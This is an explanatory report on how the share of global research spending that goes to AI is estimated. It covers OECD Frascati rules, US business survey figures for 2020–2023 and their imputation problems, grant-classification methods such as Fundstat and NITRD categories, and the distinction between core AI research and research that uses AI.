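# How much of the world's research spending goes to AI, and how it is measured

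## What counts as research spending and how the world total is added up

In official statistics, research spending is the money that companies, universities, governments and charities spend on producing new knowledge and turning it into new products and processes. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, estimates that the world may have spent $3.8 trillion on research in 2024 (OECD, 2026). Some of that money goes to artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that learn from data to do tasks such as writing text, recognising images or producing software, but there is no official figure for how much.

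AI's share of the world's research spending is the amount spent on AI research divided by the total spent on all research. A few international agencies estimate the world total from national surveys, some of them years old. Nobody collects the AI figure worldwide, partly because the standard international list of research fields, which has six broad headings and 42 narrower ones, does not include AI. The nearest heading, "computer and information sciences", also covers databases, programming languages and much else, so a country can follow the international rules and still have no AI figure to report. A country that wanted one would also have to decide whether to count only core AI research, which is meant to create or improve AI methods and models, or to include AI-using research, such as drug discovery in which AI is a tool.

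### The definition and its five tests

The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* sets the rules for what counts as research spending. It is the current edition of a handbook that national experts first agreed in 1963. It defines research and experimental development as "creative and systematic work" that aims to add to what people know and to find new uses for it.

The definition covers three types of work. Basic research seeks new knowledge with no particular application in view, such as how algorithms in general behave when handling large amounts of real-time data. Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but for a specific practical aim, such as reducing spam by studying how spammers operate. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to make new or better products and processes, and must also produce some additional knowledge.

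Most research spending goes to development. *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, from the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, divides the US total into $625 billion for experimental development, $174 billion for applied research and $138 billion for basic research. The definition is therefore broad, and a company can have research spending without doing anything that looks like science.

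It does need to pass five tests, all of them at once:

- The work is novel. It aims at findings that are new to the business and not already in use in its industry, which rules out copying and reverse engineering.
- The work is creative, in that it rests on original ideas and goes beyond routine changes to a product.
- The outcome is uncertain. At the start nobody can fix the result, the cost or the time precisely.
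- The work is systematic, with a plan, a budget and records.
- The results are transferable, so that other researchers could reproduce them. A company may keep its results secret, as long as it writes them down.

The OECD also sets a condition for counting a software project as research: completing it must depend on a scientific or technological advance, and it must aim to resolve a scientific or technological uncertainty.

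### Training, tuning, maintaining and serving an AI model

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. In training, a developer runs data through the model, often on thousands of chips for weeks or months, and adjusts the parameters until the outputs improve. Developers also do many smaller experimental runs to test a design or a mix of data, and most of these never turn into a product. Serving, also called inference, means running the finished model to answer users' requests. The parameters stay fixed during serving, and the cost rises with the number of requests.

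The manual's chapter on definitions has no entry for AI models, so statisticians have to reason by analogy from its rules on software, prototypes and pilot plants.

Training a new model mostly meets the criteria for research. The developer has a plan and a budget, keeps records, tries original methods and can't know how good the model will be until it is done. Novelty is the criterion most open to doubt. A developer that re-creates a competitor's system to catch up is arguably imitating, which doesn't count as research. But catching up often means working out methods that the leader has kept secret, which looks a lot like research, and it is hard to see how anyone could enforce the distinction in a survey.

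The OECD rules count a prototype as research while its makers are still improving it, but they exclude production runs after successful testing. This line is hard to draw for an AI model, because the prototype is also the product. There is a strong case for counting the whole training run, since the developer learns what the model can do only by finishing the run and testing the result. The best argument against this comes from the rule for the first power station of a new design, which counts only the extra cost due to its experimental nature. Under that rule, if a training run mostly repeats a known method on fresher data, most of its cost would not count.

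By default, tuning a model for one customer does not count as research, because the manual excludes customising a product for a particular use unless the work adds knowledge that significantly improves the base program. For example, a developer that uses standard methods to adapt its model to a bank's documents is not doing research. But if it discovers a better way of tuning and builds that into the main model, at least part of the work is research.

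The manual also excludes routine maintenance and any debugging done after development has ended. If a problem found after release requires new research, the manual counts that research as "feedback" R&D.

Answering users' requests counts as production, like running a factory after the pilot phase, because it involves nothing novel and little uncertainty. But when developers run models in their own research, to test them or to generate training data, the computing counts as research spending, even though the chips do the same thing as when they serve users. Companies also learn from what users type, but data collection counts as research only when it is an integral part of a research project.

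Many developers use the same chips to train AI models and to run them for users. The OECD advises companies to divide the cost of mixed-use computers between research and other activities, for example by the share of time each takes. Outsiders rarely have the records to check this split. The OECD also advises companies to record equipment spending in the year of purchase and to leave out depreciation.

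All this leaves companies a lot of room for judgement, which affects national totals. In the 2023 round of the US business survey, some companies revised their reporting to exclude spending that did not meet the definition. According to NCSES, this caused a "meaningful decrease" in the US total for 2023 compared with what the previous year's answers implied, and the figures for 2023 and 2024 are not fully comparable with earlier ones.

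### Who does the work and who pays

One organisation often pays for research that another performs, so statisticians can count the same project under either. The choice makes little difference for American business, which performed 77% of US research in 2024 and paid for 75%, according to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026). It matters much more for the federal government, which performed 8% and paid for 19%, and for universities, which performed 11% and paid for 3%.

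Counting research spending by who funds it or by who performs it gives the same national total, but mixing the two methods counts some money twice. In 2023 the US government funded research worth $142 billion in 2017 dollars, according to NCSES. About $61 billion of it stayed in federal laboratories and federally funded centres. The other $81 billion went to universities, businesses and other organisations, which then reported it as research they had performed. Adding the federal research budget to a survey of companies and universities therefore counts that $81 billion twice. The same double counting can happen when a technology company pays a start-up to do AI research and both record the sum in their accounts.

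To avoid this, the OECD recommends building national totals from the reports of those who perform the research, since they know what the money bought and in which year they spent it. A country's total covers all research performed on its territory, including work paid for from abroad, so research at a London laboratory funded by a Californian company counts toward the British total. Research that a country's own companies fund abroad is left out. This method is slower than using government budgets, which are available before surveys of the performers.

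### From national totals to a world total

National statistical offices survey the four groups that carry out research (businesses, government bodies, universities and private non-profits) and add up the spending they report. The OECD gathers the results for its members and some other large economies, 45 in all as of June 2026. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, covers much of the rest. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), another UN agency, combines both sets of data with regional sources to calculate the world total.

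Many countries have no recent data on research spending. WIPO fills these gaps by assuming that a country's ratio of research spending to GDP has not changed since it was last reported, and multiplying that ratio by current GDP (Bonaglia, Rivera León and colleagues, 2025, *Despite the Odds, Global R&D Spending Grew Again in 2024*). A research boom in a country that has stopped reporting would therefore not show up in the total. This probably matters little for estimates of AI's share. By the OECD's estimate, countries outside the OECD and China together spend close to $0.4 trillion on research, so even a 25% error there would change the world total by less than 3%.

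The published totals look further apart than that:

| Source | Year | World total | Currency basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | 2024 | $3.8 trillion | Purchasing-power dollars, apparently at 2024 prices |
| National Science Board | 2024 | $3.48 trillion | Purchasing-power dollars at current prices; OECD members and selected others only |
| Bonaglia and colleagues | 2024 | $2.87 trillion | Purchasing-power dollars at constant 2015 prices |

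Most of the gap comes from using different years' prices. WIPO's $2.87 trillion is in 2015 prices. US spending in 2024 is $782 billion in those prices, against $1,009 billion in the National Science Board's figures, which use current prices. Scaling WIPO's world total up by the same factor gives about $3.7 trillion, close to the OECD figure. The National Science Board's total is lower because it covers fewer countries. Xinhua's *AI reshapes innovation investment as deep-science startups boom* (2026) reports newer WIPO figures, in which spending grew by more than 3.3% in real terms in 2025 and is expected to reach $3.4 trillion in 2026, but it doesn't give the currency basis. Growth of about 3% a year from $2.87 trillion would reach only about $3.05 trillion by then, so WIPO has probably changed its price base or revised its data.

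The best available denominator for AI's share of research spending in 2024 is $3.8 trillion, provided the AI figure is also in 2024 dollars. Dividing that figure by a total in 2015 prices would overstate the share by nearly a third.

### What purchasing-power dollars do

Purchasing-power dollars convert each currency at the rate that equalises prices between countries. Market exchange rates would make research in cheaper countries look smaller than it is, because a salary that hires one engineer in California hires more than one in Chengdu.

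The choice of conversion rate makes a large difference for China. Its research spending in 2025 was 3.93 trillion yuan, which is about $584.5 billion at the exchange rate in Xinhua's *China's R&D spending up 8.2 pct in 2025* (2026), but about $1.1 trillion at the latest purchasing-power estimate the OECD cites, 3.5 yuan to the dollar.

The conversion rate also affects which country ranks first. *New report shows China science enterprise on the rise*, from the US National Science Foundation, puts US spending in 2022 at $923 billion, $111 billion more than China's. On the OECD's adjusted measure, China passed the United States in 2024 by 2%, with $1.028 trillion against $1.009 trillion. The US government's own figures, in current dollars and without the adjustment for international comparison, are $937 billion for 2023 and an estimated $993 billion for 2024. The OECD calculates that if 4 yuan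 bought as much research as a dollar, in line with 2020 prices, China would be at 90–95% of the US level. At market exchange rates, it would be at about 50%.

Comparisons between countries usually use purchasing-power rates, but the OECD warns that these are designed for GDP, not for research. They reflect the prices of rent and haircuts as well as laboratory time. This is a particular problem for AI because much of the money goes on internationally traded chips, which are no cheaper for a Chinese developer just because other prices in China are lower.

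The conversion also lowers AI's share of the world total if AI spending is mostly American. Converting just China's and the European Union's spending at market exchange rates would reduce the OECD's total from $3.8 trillion to roughly $3.1 trillion, and doing the same for other countries with lower prices would reduce it further. A hypothetical $100 billion of American AI research is 2.6% of the larger total and 3.2% of the smaller one.

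### How late the figures are

Official data on business research appear one to two years after the year they describe, according to the OECD's *The case for timely business R&D data* (2026). The OECD plans to release its first official figures for 2025 on 31 March 2027. Even for 2024, projections by companies and federal agencies make up 78% of the US figure.

To estimate growth before official figures are published, the OECD tracks the published accounts of 60 large companies. Their research spending grew 6% after inflation in 2025, up from 3% in 2024, and growth in software and computer services was close to 15%. The tracker has predicted official growth rates to within a percentage point or two. However, it missed the first wave of AI research, which took place in start-ups outside the 60 companies. The large companies that backed those start-ups didn't necessarily report their stakes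 as research.

Estimates of AI spending often refer to the current year, but the world total is usually two years behind, so AI's share looks larger than it is. If the total grows by 5% a year, dividing a 2026 figure for AI by the 2024 total overstates the share by about a tenth.

### Five ways of counting AI's part

With no official numerator, people who want one have used five substitutes:

- Statistical offices ask companies how much of their research is on AI, as the US business survey does, and the National Science Board takes its figure of $65 billion for 2023 from the answers.
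- Analysts sort public grants and budgets by subject and add up the ones that concern AI.
- Investors and researchers read the research expense in the accounts of large technology companies and judge how much of it is for AI.
- Others estimate what AI developers spend on research compute, the computing behind experiments, data generation and training, and leave serving out.
- The broadest tallies add up all investment in AI, including capital spending on chips and data centres, much of which would fail the five tests.

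## Asking companies how much of their research is on AI

The most direct way to measure AI research is to ask the companies that do it, because they know what their projects are for, which outsiders usually can't tell from the companies' accounts. When the question is part of a national research survey, the AI figure and the research total also come from the same companies, for the same year and under the same definition of research. They are therefore better suited to calculating AI's share than figures from different sources.

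Surveys also cover AI research outside the technology industry, which doesn't appear in the accounts of companies like Google or Microsoft. In 2022 American makers of farm machinery did about $135 million of AI research, and banks and insurers did nearly $900 million, according to NCSES's *Companies with domestic R&D paid for by the company and others*, a yearly table of AI research by industry and company size.

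The main example is the US business survey, which companies must answer by law. For 2023, NCSES and the Census Bureau sent it to 46,000 companies, chosen to represent 1.16 million. They always include the companies known to do the most research, so sampling adds little error. The standard error on total business research spending is only 0.27%, and the problems with the AI figure have other causes.

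### How the US survey asks about AI

NCSES and the Census Bureau send the survey to one coordinator in each company, who passes its sections to different specialists. The accounting questions go to accountants, and the questions about the content of the research are meant for the people who manage it.

That second group reports how much of the company's American research falls into each of four "technology focus areas": software, biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI. They report this separately for research the company paid for itself and research it did but others paid for, such as contract work. NCSES added AI to the survey in 2018.

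NCSES publishes a broad definition of AI with the results. It describes AI as "a branch of computer science and engineering devoted to making machines intelligent." Its examples include machine learning, deep learning platforms and natural language generation, which most people would now expect, but also older and more ordinary technologies such as biometrics, systems that sort objects on a production line, and software that forecasts sales. A retailer that develops a new way to predict demand could count that work as AI research if it also meets the general tests for research.

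The definition does not separate core AI research from research that uses AI. If a drug company trains a model to pick promising molecules, the managers filling in the form have to decide whether that is AI research, biotechnology research or both.

A company may put the same project in several focus areas or in none, so the amounts for each area don't add up to total research spending. In 2023 companies reported $286 billion of self-funded software research, which probably includes much of their AI research.

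### The share from 2020 to 2023

AI's share of American business research spending more than doubled from 2020 to 2023. The table is in billions of current dollars. Its 2023 figures come from NCSES's *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates, by questionnaire reference*, and the earlier ones from the industry tables for 2020, 2021 and 2022.

| Year | AI research, company's own money | AI research, paid for by others | All AI research | All business research | AI share |
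|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18.6 | 2.0 | 20.6 | 537.6 | 3.8% |
| 2021 | 25.3 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 602.5 | 4.8% |
| 2022 | 33.4 | 3.6 | 37.0 | 691.5 | 5.4% |
| 2023 | 62.4 | 2.4 | 64.8 | 721.8 | 9.0% |

Spending on AI research roughly tripled over the period, while business research spending as a whole grew by about a third. In 2023, AI made up 9.8% of spending on research that companies paid for themselves, but only 2.8% of spending on research they did for others.

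The most recent outside analysis, *The Changing Face of U.S. Corporate R&D Investment* (2026), was published in November by the St. Louis Fed, one of the regional banks in the US central banking system. It describes AI research spending as "surging". According to EconoTimes' *US businesses fund larger share of corporate research spending* (2026), the economists Hannah Rubinton and Bontu Ankit Patro found that AI's share rose from about 3% in 2019 to 9% in 2023. Software's share rose from 29% in 2011 to nearly 42% in 2023, and biotechnology's from about 9% to almost 19%.

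Rubinton and Patro used the same survey, so their analysis does not independently confirm the 9%. It does extend the series back a year and suggests that the share was already rising before 2020.

### Which industries do AI research

Three industry groups did just over four-fifths of American business AI research in 2022: information, computer and electronic products, and professional and technical services. The figures below, in billions of dollars, come from the NCSES table for that year.

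| Industry | AI research | All research | AI as a share of the industry's research | Industry's share of all business AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 15.8 | 182.3 | 8.7% | 43% |
| Computer and electronic products | 8.1 | 104.7 | 7.8% | 22% |
| Semiconductors (part of the row above) | 5.1 | 49.3 | 10.4% | 14% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 6.2 | 74.8 | 8.3% | 17% |
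| Transportation equipment | 2.0 | 71.3 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Finance and insurance | 0.9 | 17.2 | 5.2% | 2% |
| Machinery | 0.9 | 19.5 | 4.4% | 2% |
| Pharmaceuticals | 0.2 | 116.1 | 0.2% | 0.6% |

The "information" industry includes software publishers, hosting companies and web search. Chipmakers put a larger share of their research into AI than the information industry did, which shows how wide the AI category is. Designing a chip that runs AI models faster helps AI developers but isn't research on AI methods. A count of only core AI research would have to exclude at least some of that $5.1 billion, and the published tables don't show how much.

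The most surprising figure is for drug companies, which did $116 billion of research in 2022 and reported only $218 million of it as AI, down from $397 million in 2021. That is about one dollar in every 500, which seems implausibly low for all the research in which they used AI. They probably regard a project that uses AI to find a drug as drug research and don't report it under AI.

If so, the survey mostly leaves out AI-using research, at least in medicine, which suits anyone who wants a narrow measure. But the form has no instruction to answer this way, and the national figure could rise sharply if drug companies started counting such work as AI. Counting 5% of their 2022 research as AI would add $5.6 billion, or 15% of the national AI total for that year.

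### Many small companies, a few large budgets

Most of the companies that do AI research are tiny, and most of the money is in very large ones.

The Annual Business Survey, which is separate from the US business survey, covers companies of every size that have employees. According to NCSES's *Companies performing or funding artificial intelligence technology R&D, by company size*, 50,367 companies did or paid for AI research in 2021, about 1% of all employers. Of those 50,367 companies, 69% had fewer than ten employees. NCSES doesn't publish how much companies this small spend on AI research, because the US business survey only covers companies with ten or more employees.

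Among companies above that threshold that were active in AI research, 12% had 250 employees or more, but they did 89% of the research by value, according to NCSES's *Artificial Intelligence in the Business Sector*. Another 66% had 10 to 49 employees and did 4% of the research.

Large companies are more likely than small ones to do AI research. In 2021 about one in five companies with 25,000 or more employees did or funded AI research, compared with about one in a hundred companies with fewer than 20, according to NCSES's *Companies performing or funding R&D on select technologies, by company size*. The difference in budgets is far greater. In 2022 about 40 companies with at least 25,000 American employees did $17.6 billion of AI research, an average of roughly $440 million each. The average for companies with 10 to 19 employees was about $450,000.

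AI research is more concentrated in large companies than research overall. In 2022, the largest companies did 48% of AI research and 41% of research overall. Companies with 10 to 19 employees put a larger share of their research into AI than the largest companies did (9% compared with 6%), but their budgets are too small to have much effect on the total.

The national figure depends heavily on the answers of a few dozen companies. If one company with a $20 billion research budget said that 10% of its work was AI one year and 30% the next, the national figure would rise by $4 billion, even if its staff were doing the same work. That is more than a tenth of the 2022 total. The answers are confidential by law, so outsiders can't check whether this has happened.

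The two surveys also give different numbers of companies doing AI research. For 2021, the Annual Business Survey implies about 15,500 with ten or more employees, while the US business survey has 3,790. Some of the gap arises because the Annual Business Survey includes companies that only pay for AI research, and the US business survey leaves out companies with less than $50,000 of research in total. But that cut-off removed only about 4,500 companies in 2023, with $70 million of research between them, and not all of them would have been doing AI research. NCSES also warns that the US business survey is designed to measure money and is not very good at counting companies.

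The disagreement hardly affects the spending total, because the missing companies are mostly small. But it suggests that many companies are unsure whether their work is AI research.

### More than half of each figure is an estimate

NCSES flags a figure when more than half of it comes from adjustments for missing answers, and it flagged the national AI figure every year from 2020 to 2023. Companies therefore reported at most $32 billion of the $64.8 billion for 2023. The reported amount may be much lower, because NCSES uses the same flag whether adjustments make up 51% of a figure or 90%.

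Statisticians adjust for missing answers in two ways. When a company doesn't return the form, they give more weight to similar companies that did. When a company returns the form but leaves a question blank, they fill in an estimate, which is called imputation.

Blank answers seem to be a bigger problem for the AI figures than companies not responding at all. In 2023, 71% of companies responded, and among those with a history of research, respondents made up 94% of the group by size. In the 2022 table, the AI figure for companies with 25,000 or more employees is flagged, but their figure for all research is not. Evidently, most of these companies told the government how much research they did, but many didn't say how much of it was on AI.

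Biotechnology doesn't have this problem. Its 2023 figures carry no flag, while the main software, nanotechnology and AI figures do. It is probably easier for a company to identify which of its laboratories work with living cells than which of its programmers work on AI.

The trend depends on how the statisticians fill in missing answers. For large companies, analysts can check websites, annual reports and government records, but these rarely give a figure for AI research. Otherwise, a computer program can apply a ratio from the company's earlier answers or from similar companies.

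The choice of ratio can make a large difference. Suppose a company reported $10 billion of research in 2022, including $1 billion on AI. In 2023 it reports $12 billion of research but leaves the AI question blank. Applying its 2022 ratio gives an estimate of $1.2 billion. If similar companies report that a quarter of their research is now on AI, applying their ratio gives $3 billion. The first estimate would be too low if the company had moved half its engineers to AI since 2022, and the second would be too high if its AI share hadn't changed.

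Imputation can therefore miss a boom in AI research or attribute it to companies that had no such boom. The published tables don't show which ratio was used most, so readers can't tell from them whether the AI figure is too high or too low.

### How much of the 2023 jump is real

AI research grew by 40% in 2021, 28% in 2022 and 75% in 2023. The 2023 figure most needs checking, since that year's growth accounts for more than half of the rise in AI's share since 2020.

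A change in the questionnaire doesn't explain it. NCSES lists the differences between the 2022 and 2023 forms, and none of them concerns the AI question.

Some companies adopted stricter reporting in 2023, which lowered the research total and explains a little of the rise in AI's share. Removing spending unrelated to AI would raise that share without any extra AI research. NCSES hasn't said how much companies removed, but a rough upper estimate comes from assuming that business research would otherwise have kept growing at its average rate for the previous two years, about 13%. The 2023 total would then have been around $784 billion instead of $722 billion, and AI's share would have been 8.3%, still well above the 5.4% of 2022. If companies also removed some AI spending, AI research grew by more than 75%.

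A more serious possibility is that companies relabelled existing research as AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, and by the time companies filled in the 2023 survey, investors and customers were asking about AI. A manager who described a system for ranking search results as software in 2021 might well have called it AI two years later. Both answers are reasonable, since the survey's definition of AI includes machine learning and recommender systems.

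Relabelling software research as AI is hard to detect because companies can count the same project under both. If they had to put each dollar in one category, relabelling would make the software figure fall. The St. Louis Fed analysis found that in 2023, information companies put more than 86% of their research under software and about 20% under AI. These shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 6% of the industry's research, and nearly a third of its AI research, must be in both categories. The true overlap is probably much larger.

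Another reason for caution is that business spending on non-AI research grew by only 0.4% in 2023, from $654.5 billion to $657.0 billion, after growing by 11% in 2021 and 14% in 2022. AI accounts for more than nine-tenths of the growth in business research spending in 2023. Three changes could each produce this pattern, and all three probably happened: companies moved researchers to AI, they relabelled existing research as AI, and non-AI spending that didn't qualify as research was removed from the figures.

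The best evidence that much of the jump is real is that most of it came from the information industry. Information companies put 8.7% of their research spending into AI in 2022 and about 20% in 2023, while most of the other large industries that Rubinton and Patro examined were below 5%. If the information industry's research budget was about the same size in both years, its spending on AI research rose by roughly $21 billion, three-quarters of the national increase. These companies had the most reason to change course after ChatGPT. If the jump had come mainly from companies labelling more of their research as AI because the term was fashionable, it would probably have shown up more in banks, carmakers and drug companies.

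That argument is weaker than it looks, because the information industry also has the most software that could plausibly be called AI. Imputation may also matter most there. In 2022 the AI figure for the part of the industry that includes web search rose by 76%, and more than half of that year's figure was estimated.

Companies' spending on AI research funded by others fell by a third in 2023, from $3.6 billion to $2.4 billion, while their spending on AI research they funded themselves rose by 87%. Customers may have cut back, but the drop could easily be noise in a small and poorly reported number.

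AI's share of American business research almost certainly rose in 2023, but the size of the rise is uncertain. If AI research had kept growing at its average rate for the previous two years, it would have reached about $50 billion, or 6.9% of the total. A reasonable estimate from the survey is that the share was between 7% and 9%. That range assumes the earlier figures are right, though they have the same flags.

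### The 2024 survey and other countries

The 2024 figure will help test whether relabelling caused much of the 2023 jump. If it did, growth should slow once companies have finished relabelling their projects.

SSTI, an American organisation that promotes technology-based economic development, puts the total for 2024 at $765 billion in its *Useful Stats*. SSTI gives no AI figure, and the St. Louis Fed analysis, published in November 2026, covers years only up to 2023. If AI's share stayed at 9%, spending on AI research in 2024 would be about $69 billion. If that spending returned to its growth rate before the jump, about 34% a year, it would be $87 billion, or 11% of the total.

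SSTI reports that the 2024 total rose 6.9%, but the increase over the published 2023 total of $721.8 billion is 6.0%. NCSES revises each year's results for about a year after publishing them, so it has probably lowered the 2023 total to around $716 billion. That alone would barely change AI's share, but a revision to the AI figure could change it more.

Even an accurate American figure would cover only research done in the United States. In 2023 companies in the survey spent another $137 billion of their own money on research they carried out abroad, and NCSES has no AI figure for it. That research counts towards other countries' totals, so the AI part would appear in official figures only if those countries' surveys had a question about AI. ONS's *Business enterprise research and development, UK* notes that the latest British survey, for 2024, used the same questions as the one for 2023,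 so it added none about AI.

Australia and New Zealand, by contrast, list artificial intelligence and machine learning as separate fields in their joint classification of research, revised in 2020. A company that divides its spending among these fields has to assign each dollar to only one, so it can't also count its AI research as software. But it might count a project that uses AI to study proteins entirely as biology. This method would probably give a lower figure than the American one for the same companies, so adding figures from the two would not give a consistent total.

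## Sorting public grants and budgets by subject

Public funders usually keep a written description of every project they pay for, so analysts can read the descriptions, decide which projects concern AI and add up the money. The main advantage over a survey, where each respondent may understand "AI" differently, is that one rule applies to every project. The rule may be a bad one, but anyone who disagrees with it can change it and repeat the count. Analysts can also apply the rule to old grants, whereas they cannot rerun a 2005 company survey with new questions.

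Sorting grants by computer also saves money. The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, has used text-mining software since 2009 to sort its grants into spending categories. According to FAS, an American science policy organisation, the software replaced a manual exercise and saved about $30 million a year in staff time.

### How Fundstat finds AI grants

The OECD tried this across countries in its Fundstat project, introduced in *Measuring the AI content of government-funded R&D projects*. The study covers 13 funding agencies and programmes in Australia, Canada, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Spain, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Commission. Germany, South Korea and China are missing, and the American data come only from NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF).

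*A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D*, a summary by the researchers, describes the method:

1. The researchers collect project abstracts from the funders' databases. If a database is confidential, the funder can run the OECD's code itself and share only the results.
2. They merge two existing lists of AI terms, one from a medical indexing vocabulary and one from an academic paper.
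3. They extend the list with word2vec, a program that turns each word into a string of numbers, so that words used in similar ways get similar numbers. Words from AI journals that come out close to the original terms become candidates, and the researchers remove those that are too ambiguous. They then do the same with words from the grant databases.
4. They divide the terms into core ones, such as "machine learning" and "computer vision", and non-core ones with a double meaning. "Neural network" is non-core because it can also mean a network of brain cells.
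5. They classify a project as AI-related if its abstract contains at least one core term or at least two non-core terms.
6. They add up the funding for those projects. A project is either AI-related or not, so a grant that is only partly about AI goes in at its full value.

By this method, AI-related funding rose from $207 million in 2001 to almost $3.6 billion in 2019. That overstates the growth, because some funders' records don't cover the whole period. Among funders with data for every year from 2008 to 2018, funding rose from $525 million to $2.2 billion, or about 15% a year.

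Four of the 13 funders put 10% to 15% of their money into AI in 2019: NSF, the UK research councils, the Dutch Research Council and Innovate UK. ITIF (2021), a technology policy think tank, puts NSF's share at 14.5%, up from 1.1% in 2001. These shares are well above the 3.8% that American companies reported for 2020, but Fundstat's definition is also broader. It includes projects that use existing AI tools to do something new in another field, such as medicine, and about half of the funders mostly supported such projects.

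The study's figures stop in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. *Assessing the relevance of R&D funding towards societal goals* (Aristodemou, Appelt and colleagues, 2025) replaces the word list with a trained model, but it sorts grants by their relevance to the UN's development goals, not by AI content.

Relabelling also affects text classification. Researchers write abstracts to win money, so if funders favour AI, more abstracts will mention it. A word list can't distinguish a change in what researchers do from a change in how they describe it.

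### How far the word list moves the answer

*Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019) provides the clearest test of a word list. It applied a strict rule and a generous one to 594 sub-projects in China's National Key R&D Programs, a large government scheme for applied research. The strict rule counted a sub-project if its description explicitly mentioned AI or intelligent systems, or used a term for an AI method such as neural networks. It picked out 22 sub-projects, with about 3% of the money. The generous rule also accepted "smart" systems, autonomy and robotics, and picked out 85 sub-projects, with about 13% of the money.

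Much of that extra money was probably for hardware, such as robots and "smart" infrastructure, so the generous figure is too high for most purposes. But the strict one could also be too high. In *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*, Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020) applied a rule based on the US government's definition to a larger sample from the same scheme and found only 0.7%. Reasonable estimates for the same scheme therefore differ almost twentyfold.

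### How the US government counts

US government agencies classify their own spending instead of using keyword matching. They report it to the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development programme (NITRD), which coordinates federal research on computing. NITRD's 12 categories include AI. Agencies report each programme under the category that fits its main purpose, then estimate how much of the money in the other 11 categories also supports AI.

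NITRD calls spending in its AI category "Core AI" and the AI part of spending in other categories "AI Crosscut". General methods for machine vision, for example, go in the AI category. Research on robots goes under robotics, and agencies report any AI part of it separately. The AI category also includes work on making AI systems easier to interpret and control, but there is no separate figure for that work.

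The latest figures, in billions of dollars, come from NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026):

| Fiscal year | AI category | AI inside other categories | Total | Defence department's part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, actual | 2.24 | 1.67 | 3.91 | 0.81 |
| 2025, estimated | 2.36 | 1.83 | 4.19 | 0.85 |
| 2026, requested | 1.83 | 0.99 | 2.82 | 0.64 |

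The 2025 total is 2.2% of the $192.2 billion that the Congressional Research Service estimates for all federal research that year. The 2026 figure is the president's request, and Congress sets the budget, so the fall may not happen. The current estimate for 2025 is about a quarter higher than the $3.3 billion requested for that year.

The defence column includes DARPA, the department's agency for speculative research, which accounts for $324 million of the 2025 figure. It excludes classified programmes. According to Federal Budget IQ's *R&D in IT and Artificial Intelligence*, the report for 2023 was the first to include all unclassified defence programmes, so any growth from earlier years would partly reflect better coverage. NITRD's website describes the series as "nondefense" but lists several defence offices among the contributors.

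Even the unclassified figure looks low. The defence department committed $93 billion to research in 2025, according to NSF's *The U.S. Science and Engineering Enterprise in a Changing World* (2026), so by NITRD's count less than 1% of it went to AI. Acharya and Arnold cite a Bloomberg Government estimate that the department planned to spend $4 billion on AI research in 2020 alone. Much of the difference is probably AI work inside weapons programmes, which the department wouldn't report as computing research.

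Leaving the sorting to agencies also brings back the main problem with surveys. NSF's own count of its AI spending, published in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, doesn't match what NITRD reports for NSF. By NSF's count, the 2026 request would raise its AI funding by 3% from 2024, from $636 million to $655 million. In the NITRD tables, it would fall by 37%, from $825 million to $517 million.

### Core AI research and AI-using research

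The biggest disagreement is over whether to count research in other fields that uses AI. In *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) used a language model to classify 58,746 NIH projects from 2025 by their titles, abstracts and key terms. The model was told to pick out projects in which AI had a substantive role, whether the researchers were developing AI or applying it. It picked out 9,363. Multiplying that number by the average award for those projects gives $6.3 billion, or 18% of the money in the sample.

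NIH's figures in the NITRD tables for the same year are far lower. NIH reported $1.26 billion of AI research in total, about 3.5% of the same money. Only $289 million of that was in the AI category, which is 0.8% of the same money.

The language model probably counted too many projects as AI. The phrases describing those it counted include "computational modeling" and "bioinformatics for gene expression analysis", which often involve no AI. But this can't explain most of the gap. NIH reported only $2.97 billion of computing research of any kind to NITRD, less than half of the language model's total. So NIH must regard most of these projects as biology or medicine, whatever software they use.

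The most useful way to separate core AI research from AI-using research is by the open question each project addresses. If the question is how to make AI systems work better, the project is core AI research, even if its data are X-rays. If the question belongs to another field and AI is a tool for answering it, the project is AI-using research. This fits the *Frascati Manual*, whose tests also depend on what is new and uncertain about the work.

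AI's share of research spending should include only core AI research, with research that uses AI reported as a separate figure. As AI becomes an ordinary tool, a share that combines the two will drift towards 100% whatever happens to research on AI itself. Nobody counts every project that uses a computer as computer science. There is still a decent case for combining them, because applied projects sometimes produce new AI methods, and anyone who wants to know how much of science depends on AI needs the broad figure.

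Neither of the main official counts separates core AI research from applications of AI. Fundstat combines the two. NITRD's "Core AI" category, by the definition that Colvin and colleagues quote, includes "the novel application of these techniques to various domains" unless another category covers the work. That probably explains why the Department of Agriculture reported $102 million in the AI category in 2025.

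A hypothetical $1 million grant to train a neural network to spot early tumours on breast scans shows how much the sorting rule matters. Collecting the scans and paying radiologists to label them costs $500,000, following up the patients costs $200,000, and building, training and testing the network costs $300,000.

| Rule | What it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Projects whose main aim is to improve AI | $0 |
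| Broad | Every project that develops or uses AI | $1,000,000 |
| Fractional | The part of each project spent on AI work | $300,000 |

A thousand such grants would add nothing, $1 billion or $300 million to the national total.

Small changes to the grant can reverse these results. If the team's aim were a new way to train networks on very few examples, with breast scans as the test case, the full $1 million would count under the narrow rule. Fundstat's version of the broad rule depends more on the abstract's wording than on the work itself. An abstract that mentions "machine learning" would qualify, but one that mentions only a "neural network" would not, because that is a single non-core term.

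The fractional rule requires a breakdown of costs that abstracts don't contain, so although it seems the fairest, in practice somebody has to guess the fraction. In the NITRD tables, for example, NIH reports 40.3% of its data management research and 24.3% of its computing infrastructure as AI in 2024, 2025 and the 2026 request. Repeating the same percentages is understandable, since the last two years are projections, but it means the tables can't show whether AI is taking up more of NIH's work.

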